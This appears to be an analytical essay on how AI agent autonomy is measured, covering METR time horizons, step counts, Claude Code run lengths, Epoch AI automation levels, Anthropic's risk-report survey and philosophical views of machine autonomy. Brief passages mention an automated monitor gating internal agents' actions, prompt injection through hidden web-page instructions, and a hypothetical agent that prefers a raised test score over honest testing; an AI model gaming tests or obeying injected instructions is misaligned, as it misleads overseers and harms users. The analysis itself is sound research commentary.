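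METR has since changed its tests. In September, when METR (2026) examined how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research, it used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's newest evaluation of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two additions, one of which is a group of tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original test. These tasks extend the test's range, but when METR estimates a task's length instead of timing someone, any error also affects the time horizon.

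The other addition is a group of open-ended tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent with a horizon of many hours in programming may therefore be a poor choice for an afternoon of deciding what to test next.

Unlike Jaques's time span, a horizon measures capability, under conditions where nobody interrupts the agent and its mistakes harm no one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's figures with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI, and finds far shorter horizons in real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

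Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks, which a computer can mark. Part of the gap may come from which tasks employees give an agent and what standard they judge the results by, so the company data don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But the data are evidence against assuming that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can be left alone to do 12 hours of somebody's job.

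### Counting steps instead of hours

Human time is also a flawed measure of difficulty because it depends on who does the task. If one programmer needs an hour for a repair and another needs three, the same agent could get very different horizons depending on which of them METR hired. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) object that completion times mix the demands of a task with the abilities of the people who do it, and propose counting the task's steps instead.

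Their method starts from records of what agents did in existing tests. It groups small actions, such as mouse clicks, into steps that each have a goal, and then groups those steps into larger ones. Changing the look of a presentation, for example, might consist of choosing a colour theme and adjusting the title fonts. Its complexity would then be 2, the number of steps at the finest level. An agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which it succeeds often enough:

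autonomy = max {*k* : success rate at complexity *k* ≥ *H*}

The user chooses the threshold *H*. Suppose it is 80 per cent, and an agent succeeds on 95, 90, 84, 76, 81 and 60 per cent of tasks at complexities 1 to 6. Its autonomy is 5, the highest complexity at which it meets the threshold, even though it falls short at 4. A more cautious definition would give 3, the last level before the first failure. Such dips could occur in practice, since Wang and colleagues report that agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly in simpler tasks. METR's curve always falls as tasks get longer, so it would not show such a dip.

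Wang and colleagues tested whether their levels put tasks in the right order by asking a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels. It rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6 per cent of comparisons. This is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but about one comparison in six did not support the order.

The count also treats all steps alike, so copying a number into a spreadsheet may count the same as finding the mistake in a proof. It leaves out how steps depend on one another and how conditions change during the work, because Wang and colleagues could not estimate these reliably from task descriptions. The time a person takes reflects all of these difficulties, but it also depends on that person's ability. Wang and colleagues' objection to METR's use of human time is sound, but counting steps distorts the measurement in a different way.

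A low score may also result from a lack of difficult tests. Wang and colleagues mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto American occupations. Outside computing, business and office work, they found few tasks with a complexity above 6. Computing and mathematical occupations dominated the tests but make up only 7.6 per cent of employment. Only 1.4 per cent of the examples came from management, although 88 per cent of management work is digital, so the method provides little evidence yet of how well an agent would manage a project.

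The measure is still useful for deciding what to delegate. If an agent can't reach an 80 per cent success rate on a whole algorithm, its user can divide the algorithm into parts simple enough for the agent and hand them over one at a time. The user would get more work out of the agent, but its autonomy under this definition wouldn't change, because the definition measures capability, despite its name.

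### How long Claude Code runs

Anthropic's study of agents in practice measures what people actually leave to an agent. For each turn in Claude Code, the company recorded the time from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Over three months, the 99.9th percentile of these times, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed.

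Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly, even though new models were released at intervals. The company plotted a seven-day average, which would blur a sudden jump, but a large jump should still be visible over three months. So users probably began to trust the same models with longer tasks, or found more ambitious uses for them.

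The other comparison is weaker. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. But Claude might finish a five-hour human task in 20 minutes, so an agent could complete the longest tasks it can handle every day without ever producing a 42-minute turn. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, so we can't use their ratio to measure how much autonomy agents leave unused.

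Inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff intervened less often. These results are consistent with an overhang, meaning that the agent could already work more independently than people let it, since staff gave it more freedom and got better work. The results could also be explained by the models improving over the same months.

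Run length also depends on the users, so it can fall even if Claude is no less able to work alone. The longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people also returned from the holidays with more narrowly defined work projects in place of hobby projects.

Even two measures of independence taken from the same sessions can give opposite results. Experienced users let Claude act without approval more often than beginners do, which suggests that Claude is more independent with them. But they also interrupt it more, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions, which suggests that it is less independent. These users seem to have stopped checking each action in advance and started watching for trouble.

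Neither count measures who makes the important choices. To find out, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This split resembles Bailyn's division between strategic and operational autonomy, although the planning category also included the choice of approach, which she would have called operational.

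The same study found that Claude took about 12 actions per prompt from experts in the subject and about five per prompt from novices. An agent can therefore work more independently because its user knows what to ask for.

### Levels for the work of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) introduced the automation levels that Anthropic later used to describe its own research. Epoch AI wanted to track how far AI has automated the work of AI companies, but found the task descriptions in O\*NET, the American occupational database, too vague. It listed more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the stages of a research project. For example, the category for running experiments includes watching a training run and handling problems as they appear. Epoch AI's staff rated each task by how far they thought current AI automated it.

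| Level | Label | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with looking things up or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
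| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The levels combine how much work the AI does with how closely a person directs and reviews it. These usually change together, but not always. In the laboratory with the falling test score, an agent might produce the whole diagnosis from one typed sentence, and a researcher might then check every line. The brief instruction would suggest AL4, but the close checking would suggest AL2. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and invites better methods.

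Reaching the top level also depends on permission. If a company requires a person to approve every result, its work can't rise above AL4, however capable its models become. The levels therefore measure how independently the models actually work within what the company allows.

Anthropic's automation index, published in September 2026, applies the levels to the company's own research and development. Raj reported that 26 per cent of the work was at AL4 in August and more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. These figures imply that AI had some part in nearly all the work but that people still closely directed most of it. Anthropic used its own Claude models to make the ratings, and they may have rated Claude too generously.

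Consistent overrating would not explain the rise on its own. If the rater recognised all the real AL4 work but also wrongly rated 10 per cent of lower-level work as AL4, a true share of 18 per cent would appear as about 26 per cent (18 + 0.1 × 82). But the same error rate would have produced a figure of at least 10 per cent in February, when the published figure was under 1 per cent. The error rate would need to have grown between the two months, perhaps because a different model did the rating or because more of the work lay close to the border. Researchers could test this by rating a sample of tasks from each month themselves and comparing their ratings with Claude's.

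A change in the mix of work could also raise the index. A laboratory might do 100 tasks a month, including 20 coding tasks at AL4. If cheap coding agents made it worthwhile to do 60 coding tasks, and the other 80 tasks continued as before, the share at AL4 would rise from 20 to 43 per cent (60 out of 140), though no kind of task had moved up a level. The rise would probably be much smaller if the laboratory weighted tasks by the hours its staff spent on them.

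Epoch AI recognises that its list of human research tasks could become outdated. Researchers write memos to inform one another, for example, but AI systems might share results in some other way and never need to write memos. If AI systems made progress in ways that human researchers don't, the list could miss the most important work.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies need several measures because no single measure tracks automation perfectly. It proposes recording how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems have permission to do. A list of permissions would measure authorisation directly, unlike test scores or run lengths.

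### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company could report more work at AL4 without getting better research from it. METR investigated the results in an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to interviews with staff, results from unreleased models, and data about training runs and computing power.

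METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

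METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, though it considered this figure very uncertain. If the causes simply add up, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate (1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated their own productivity gains.

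Staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and seldom contributed entirely on its own. A large effect on progress therefore doesn't require a high degree of autonomy, just as a good technician can double a laboratory's output while following a checklist. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is compatible with the automation index, because Claude may lead a quarter of the work even if that quarter contains many routine experiments and few of the ideas a new model depends on.

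Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The company said that publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR also pointed out that the acceleration may look larger than it was, because its main index covers tasks with easily checked answers and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

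### Changing one figure at a time

The time horizon, the number of steps, the length of a run and the automation level can each change while the others stay the same. In the table below, the first row gives starting figures for the agent that investigates falling test scores, and each later row shows the figures after one change to that starting point. The figures are invented and leave out small side effects.

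| Change | Time horizon | Steps handled reliably | Longest run | Automation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 6 | 30 minutes | AL3 |
| A new model solves problems that take an expert a day of thought but few steps | **8 hours** | 6 | 30 minutes | AL3 |
| A new model keeps track of more steps, each of them quick | 4 hours | **12** | 30 minutes | AL3 |
| Better hardware runs the same model twice as fast | 4 hours | 6 | **15 minutes** | AL3 |
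| The agent plans the whole investigation but still reports every half hour | 4 hours | 6 | 30 minutes | **AL4** |

Changing an agent's permissions can have a similar effect. If the agent no longer had to seek approval for each command but the laboratory still set every stage of the investigation, the agent's longest run might rise to 90 minutes. Its automation level would stay at AL3, and its test scores would not change, because it never had to seek approval during the tests.

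Two of these figures moved in opposite directions in early 2026. Claude Code's longest turns got shorter after the middle of January, while the time horizon of Anthropic's best public model on METR's chart rose from about five hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6. Someone who followed only one of these figures would have concluded either that Claude was becoming less autonomous or that its autonomy had more than doubled.

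## Grading AI agents by human job levels

A time horizon of 12 hours means little to people who don't follow AI research, but most people have some idea of what an intern or a junior researcher can do. AI companies have begun to compare their agents with employees, and Anthropic has used one such comparison to help judge whether a model is dangerous. A job grade combines several properties, so it can be hard to say which of them an agent shares with the employee it is supposed to equal.

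### Claude on Anthropic's career ladder

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic measures Claude's progress against the stages its employees move through. They start with specified tasks, then work toward goals, and eventually choose which problems to work on. The table shows Anthropic's example of an assignment at each stage and the main evidence about Claude.

| Stage | Example of an assignment | Main evidence about Claude |
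|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Fix an export button that doesn't work | Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026 |
| Working towards a goal | Find out why the network slows down under heavy load | Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended problems |
| Choosing the problem | Decide what the team should build next quarter | Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher at 64 per cent of selected moments |

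The first figure measures how much code Claude writes, but an engineer may have planned and reviewed all of it. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

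Claude's success rate on open-ended problems rose by 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

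The company also gave a group of agents the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored methods by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

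This is good evidence that Claude can work at the second stage when someone can score the result. Anthropic has no comparable evidence for the third stage, and acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. The test of next steps covers decisions within an investigation that a researcher had already begun. In Bailyn's terms, it mostly measures the judgement needed for operational autonomy, so even a perfect result would not show that Claude could decide what a team should build.

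### What the next-step test can show

Anthropic chose the 129 moments in this test because the researcher had just taken a detour. This selection favours the model. Suppose two researchers each choose well 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If we look only at moments when the first chose badly, the second will choose well at about 80 per cent of them and appear far better. The second could at best match the first in a sample of moments when the first chose well.

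The judge had a similar bias. It had evidence that the researcher's choice had failed, but none about whether the model's suggestion would have failed too, because nobody had tried it.

Anthropic checked for this by running the test on another 127 moments, at which the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions at only about 20 per cent of these. If that figure applies to the best model, and a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours while the rest are strong moves, then the model would beat the researcher at this share of all decisions:

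0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

If one in ten of the researcher's decisions were detours, the model would win about 24 per cent of the time. It would win half the time only if more than two thirds were detours. Real sessions also contain many decisions that are neither detours nor strong moves, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The rise from 51 to 64 per cent between November and April is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. To find out which level of employee Claude resembles, Anthropic could give some of its junior and senior researchers the same moments and have the judge score their suggestions too.

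### Sixteen opinions about an L4 researcher

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considered the risk that a model could automate research and so cause a catastrophe. The company judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low, partly because it thought the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff, because models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests.

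Anthropic calls entry-level researchers L4. This job grade is unrelated to L4 on Mirsky's scale, to Level 4 in driving, and to automation level AL4, at which AI leads a task. An agent could do many small chores at AL4 and still be unable to replace any L4 researcher.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven of the 16 respondents chose it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

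One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR treated this as a significant fault in its original review of May 2026, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR also criticised the survey's answer options. Even with the count corrected, sixteen people who each thought there was a 45 per cent chance of automating junior researchers within three months would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought the chance was 1 per cent. A 45 per cent chance would hardly be reassuring, so METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent or letting people write in any percentage.

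METR also objected to the survey's framing. Staff could see from the title and first sentence that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that requires stronger protections. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Both could have encouraged answers that made the model look less capable. Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could have had the same effect, because anyone whose answer mistakenly implied less risk had no chance to correct it. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received of these conversations, and it classed the framing and the follow-ups as minor issues.

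METR also considered the small sample a minor issue. If the 15 people who eventually said no were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, as many as 18 per cent of their colleagues could disagree, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A larger survey would narrow that range, but the staff's opinion could still be wrong.

METR doubts that people can judge such things accurately, because of its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It is especially sceptical when people who have hardly used a model estimate what it could do with better tools. Anthropic itself cites METR's research as showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. If the L4 respondents made the same mistake, they would have rated Opus 4.6 too highly. The framing would have pushed their answers the other way, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

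METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of use with no credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

The five respondents' explanations also show a problem with the question. An L4 researcher writes code and runs experiments, but she also remembers last month's failures, notices when a colleague's result looks odd and can take over a project when someone leaves. One respondent may have imagined an agent that completes the tasks a manager gives a new researcher, and another an agent that could replace her on the team, which is much harder.

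### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

METR had another objection, which would apply even if the survey were perfect. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, research could speed up enormously while people still chose its direction. The danger could then arise even though AI could not completely replace any employee. Anthropic made much the same argument in June, writing that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements and that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good judgement about what to study.

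A company can instead measure the pace of research directly. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached that threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises Anthropic's position as being that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still compares its models with employees, and *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on the August report, points to two sections on how close the models come to substituting for the company's staff.

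In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low but found the evidence inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, this time from the models of 15 July, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR drew on 11 weeks of work inside the company for this review, whereas in May it had relied mainly on published results and correspondence.

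Staff estimates had also become harder to interpret. In March, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. The Indian Express reports that by the time of METR's investigation, users of the most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times, twice what staff had said a few months earlier. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because progress depends on computing power as well as staff output, so one can't be inferred from the other.

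Measuring pace avoids having to decide what counts as an L4, but it leaves open how independently the AI worked.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has also named its goals after human jobs. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities.

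This requires more skill than most companies expect of an intern, who would seldom be able to finish a task that takes an experienced researcher several days, even with unlimited time. The rest of the definition does fit an intern, because someone else defines the task and directs the work. "Intern" therefore seems to describe what the system is authorised to do better than what it is capable of doing.

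According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. That share excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded on 60 of 100 tasks and people helped with 55 per cent of those, the agents would have completed only 27 alone.

The system can need help and still count as an intern, since human interns need plenty. But an intern who is stuck usually knows it and finds someone to ask. With an agent, the supervisor may have to notice the mistake herself, which takes more of her time and skill than answering a question. A count of interventions doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of help, and it also includes trivial help, such as supplying a missing password.

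OpenAI's next goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028, a model that could "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted in The Indian Express. The titles "intern" and "researcher" suggest an ordinary human career. People move from the first to the second largely by learning which questions are worth asking, and nobody yet knows whether AI systems will learn this by getting better at assigned tasks.

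### Two papers their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared agents with particular researchers working on the same question. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One was about how far the personas of language models can be controlled, and the other about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The papers' authors wrote out their research questions without hinting at promising approaches.

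An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days to write a conference paper on each question, with $3,000 for model usage, a separate computing budget and full internet access. It could not look up the answers, because the authors had not published them. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in the software around the model, to extend the deadline by a day (included in the six days) and to ask for clearer writing. Of the eleven collaborators who had predicted whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, nine expected that they would.

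The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own but abandoned them after small, unconvincing tests. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

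Both agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as Kirgis and colleagues did. The agents usually responded by adding caveats, and neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. When the researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

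It is hard to assign these agents a job grade. They handled the computers better than many doctoral students could, but a student who read the rules would have kept to nine pages, and a supervisor would probably have stopped her from abandoning her best idea after one small experiment. The study also didn't test people under the same conditions. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and a student with six days might well have had her paper rejected too. But lack of time can't fully explain why the agents' papers were rejected, because they left so much of their budget unused.

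The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept this limitation and note that two papers are a very small sample. They also don't know how much of the work at AI companies is this open-ended.

Results look very different when agents have a score to improve. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85 per cent of a gap in a model's safety against deception by repeatedly testing their ideas, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. These agents could check each idea against a benchmark, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. An employer who saw only Anthropic's result might rank the agents above the company's researchers, but might not hire them after seeing only the two rejected papers.

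### Why human grades fit agents poorly

A job grade is useful to an employer because a few facts about a person predict many others. Suppose engineering skill and research judgement have a correlation of 0.8 among researchers. Researchers whose skill is two standard deviations above the mean will then average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in judgement (0.8 × 2). A manager who has seen only such a researcher's code can reasonably expect them to run an experiment sensibly. But that correlation comes from people who learned both abilities by doing research for years. An AI model learns differently, so the manager can't use the same figure to predict an agent's judgement from its code. The two rejected papers suggest that such a prediction would be too optimistic.

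Trust in a person also usually grows with her skill, because colleagues watch her work and learn whether she is careful and honest. Companies can use an agent's skill without trusting it as much. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, blocking about one decision in 47,000. Few new researchers would accept a job in which a machine had to approve everything they typed, but this arrangement lets the company give agents demanding work while keeping their authorisation narrow.

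Accountability is harder to transfer to agents. A researcher who hides a failed experiment may lose her job and her reputation, which is one reason to believe her reports. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented data, so in this respect the agents were at least as honest as an employer would want. But if the agents had invented a result, the people who submitted the paper would have had to answer for it. A person who is promoted takes on some of her supervisor's responsibility, but an agent moved to a higher grade would leave that responsibility with its supervisor.

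A grade also implies something about future ability. Companies hire junior researchers partly for what they will be able to do in two years, and an L4 who never improved would disappoint her manager. An agent may improve suddenly when its developer releases a new model, or stay the same for months. It can also run as thousands of copies at once, so a bad habit that would spoil one L4 researcher's experiments may spoil thousands of experiments in the same way.

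The official research grades discussed earlier also combine different properties, but evaluators using the American guide rate supervision, originality and the other factors separately before adding them up. A company could also grade an agent separately on each part of a job, without adding up the grades.

### What job grades are good for

Job grades still have advantages. Managers have years of practice in judging junior staff, and a regulator or an investor who has never heard of time horizons can understand what it would mean to replace a junior employee. Real jobs also include vague requests, broken tools and priorities that change midweek, and benchmarks leave out most of these. A whole job is also much harder for a model to outgrow than a test, and Anthropic turned to its survey because its models had outgrown most of its tests.

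A grade can also serve as a warning. If an agent could replace an entry-level researcher, a company could add thousands of them as fast as it could buy computing power. For this warning, it matters little whether the agent has an employee's sense of responsibility.

The comparison would be more convincing if companies tested it instead of asking for opinions. A laboratory could spend three months assigning each piece of L4 work at random to a new researcher or an agent, recording how much help each needed, and having managers grade the results without knowing who had produced them. It might find that the agent did 70 per cent of its assignments as well as the new researchers but needed help with half of those. That finding would be far more useful than a statement that the agent was or wasn't an L4.

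Even this test would cover only the work that managers assign. A new researcher who notices that a test file looks wrong and spends an afternoon finding out why is doing part of her job, though nobody assigned it.

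## The argument for a common scale, premise by premise

A company that compares an agent with an employee assumes that one scale can measure both. That assumption rests on four premises:

1. People and AI agents share the property that the scale grades.
2. The dimensions of that property yield a single order.
3. The indicators that graders rely on mean the same in people and in agents.
4. The agent that receives the grade is well defined.

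If all four premises are true, a grader can rank an engineer and an agent on one scale. A premise can hold for one property and fail for another, so a defender of a common scale for unsupervised work and a critic of a common scale for personal autonomy may both be right.

### Whether machines share the property

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) finds the usual engineering sense of autonomy oddly weak, because it assumes that the machine has a fixed goal by which people can judge its actions. Philosophers usually mean the capacity to choose one's own goal. A robotic mower that cuts a lawn all summer without an operator is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but it cannot decide whether the grass should be short.

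Some people hold that machines can only have the weaker property. One argument is that a rational machine could never choose its own final goal, because an agent that does everything for the sake of its final goal has no reason to replace it. Suppose an agent's final goal is to raise a model's test score, and it considers adopting the goal of honest testing instead. Honest testing might lower the score, so the change would be a mistake by the standard of the agent's present goal.

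Totschnig rejects the view of goals underlying this argument. Totschnig points out that factory robots perform delicate tasks reliably because engineers have prepared their surroundings in detail. An agent that works outside such prepared surroundings has to interpret its goal. If someone has altered the test file, for instance, the agent must decide whether the number on the screen is still the score it was supposed to raise. A commentary also called *Fully Autonomous AI* explains that, in Totschnig's view, a system would need a nuanced understanding of its goals to be able to change them, and its values would govern the change.

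Totschnig claims only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone can build it today. He also doesn't show that a machine owns the goals it can change, since a memory fault could change a goal too. On Christman's test, an aim is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she acquired it. An agent gets its aims from training and instructions, but people get many of theirs from their upbringing, so an outside origin doesn't disqualify the agent. However, nobody knows whether an agent can feel alienated from anything. If we asked it, the same training that produced the aim would also shape the answer.

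On a different approach, ownership depends on the body. An animal's search for food seems to be its own project because the animal will die if it finds none. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, defines autonomy as operational closure, which roughly means that a system's processes depend on and sustain one another. Today's software agents do poorly by this standard. A company keeps their computers running, and nothing an agent does for its user helps keep the agent in existence. A robot that had to find its own power and repair itself would do better, even if it were much less intelligent.

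Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, makes the best case for a partial overlap. He treats machine autonomy as a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without real-time human input. A machine is more autonomous if it responds to more kinds of input and can act in a wider range of conditions. He argues that autonomy in both people and machines involves governing oneself across a range of significant choices. Taking on such choices increases autonomy, and handing them to someone else reduces it. For example, a manager gives away the same decision whether a human assistant or an AI agent chooses the suppliers.

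Formosa also lists differences between people and machines. Human autonomy requires authentic values, meaningful options, and attitudes such as self-respect and trust in one's own judgement. Others have a duty to respect it, usually by asking for consent. He thinks worries about manipulation and surveillance apply only to people. One possible objection is that an attacker can manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. This wrongs the agent's user, whose work suffers, but Formosa could reply that there is no sign yet that anyone has wronged the agent.

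People and machines can both gain autonomy despite this overlap. Formosa argues against treating autonomy as a fixed stock to be divided, because a machine can improve a person's skills or help her reach more valuable ends. A researcher who hands her coding to an agent loses some operational choices but may gain time to pick her own problems. The agent's score on a common scale could therefore rise without hers falling.

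Critics also worry about how a shared word affects people's thinking. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) argue that autonomy is normative in human life and descriptive in engineering, and that using one vocabulary for both encourages people to confuse what is with what ought to be. If an agent scored 8 and a nurse scored 6, some readers would assume that the agent's choices deserved more deference. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, asks instead how the concept of personal autonomy changes when people extend it to AI, particularly in defence. These are good reasons to label a scale carefully but weaker reasons to reject one, since an employee's discretion is also descriptive, and psychologists have measured it for decades without anyone's rights depending on the result.

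Some philosophers would settle the matter by looking at how people treat machines. *Could a robot flirt?* bases machine autonomy on what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment. This view would suit a scale badly, because the same agent could count as autonomous in an office where people resent its mistakes but not in one where they only file a fault report. Hakli (2016) takes the conditions of moral and legal responsibility as a natural starting point and asks whether robots can satisfy them. Segerdahl (2022), responding to Totschnig, questions the practice of projecting human self-images onto future AI. In his view, this practice has become a norm, and people argue only about which image to project.

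Machines share some of the properties that people call autonomy. An agent and an engineer can both have permission to spend money, and both can finish a job without help. The premise is unproven for personal autonomy, because it is still unclear whether agents have aims in the relevant sense. For that score, a blank is more accurate than a zero. A zero would mean that the agent has aims but none of them are its own, while a blank would mean that the question does not arise or that nobody knows the answer.

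### Whether the dimensions yield one order

Even properties that people and machines share usually have several dimensions. Suppose a grader gives an engineer and an AI agent separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how much they choose their own goals, how much they choose their own methods, and how long they work before anyone reviews the result.

| | Goal choice | Method | Unreviewed time | Total | Total after relabelling goal choice |
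|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Agent | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The agent leads 9 to 8. But the levels of goal choice are ordinal, so the grader could just as well have numbered them 1, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The engineer's level 2 would then count as 4, and she would lead 10 to 9.

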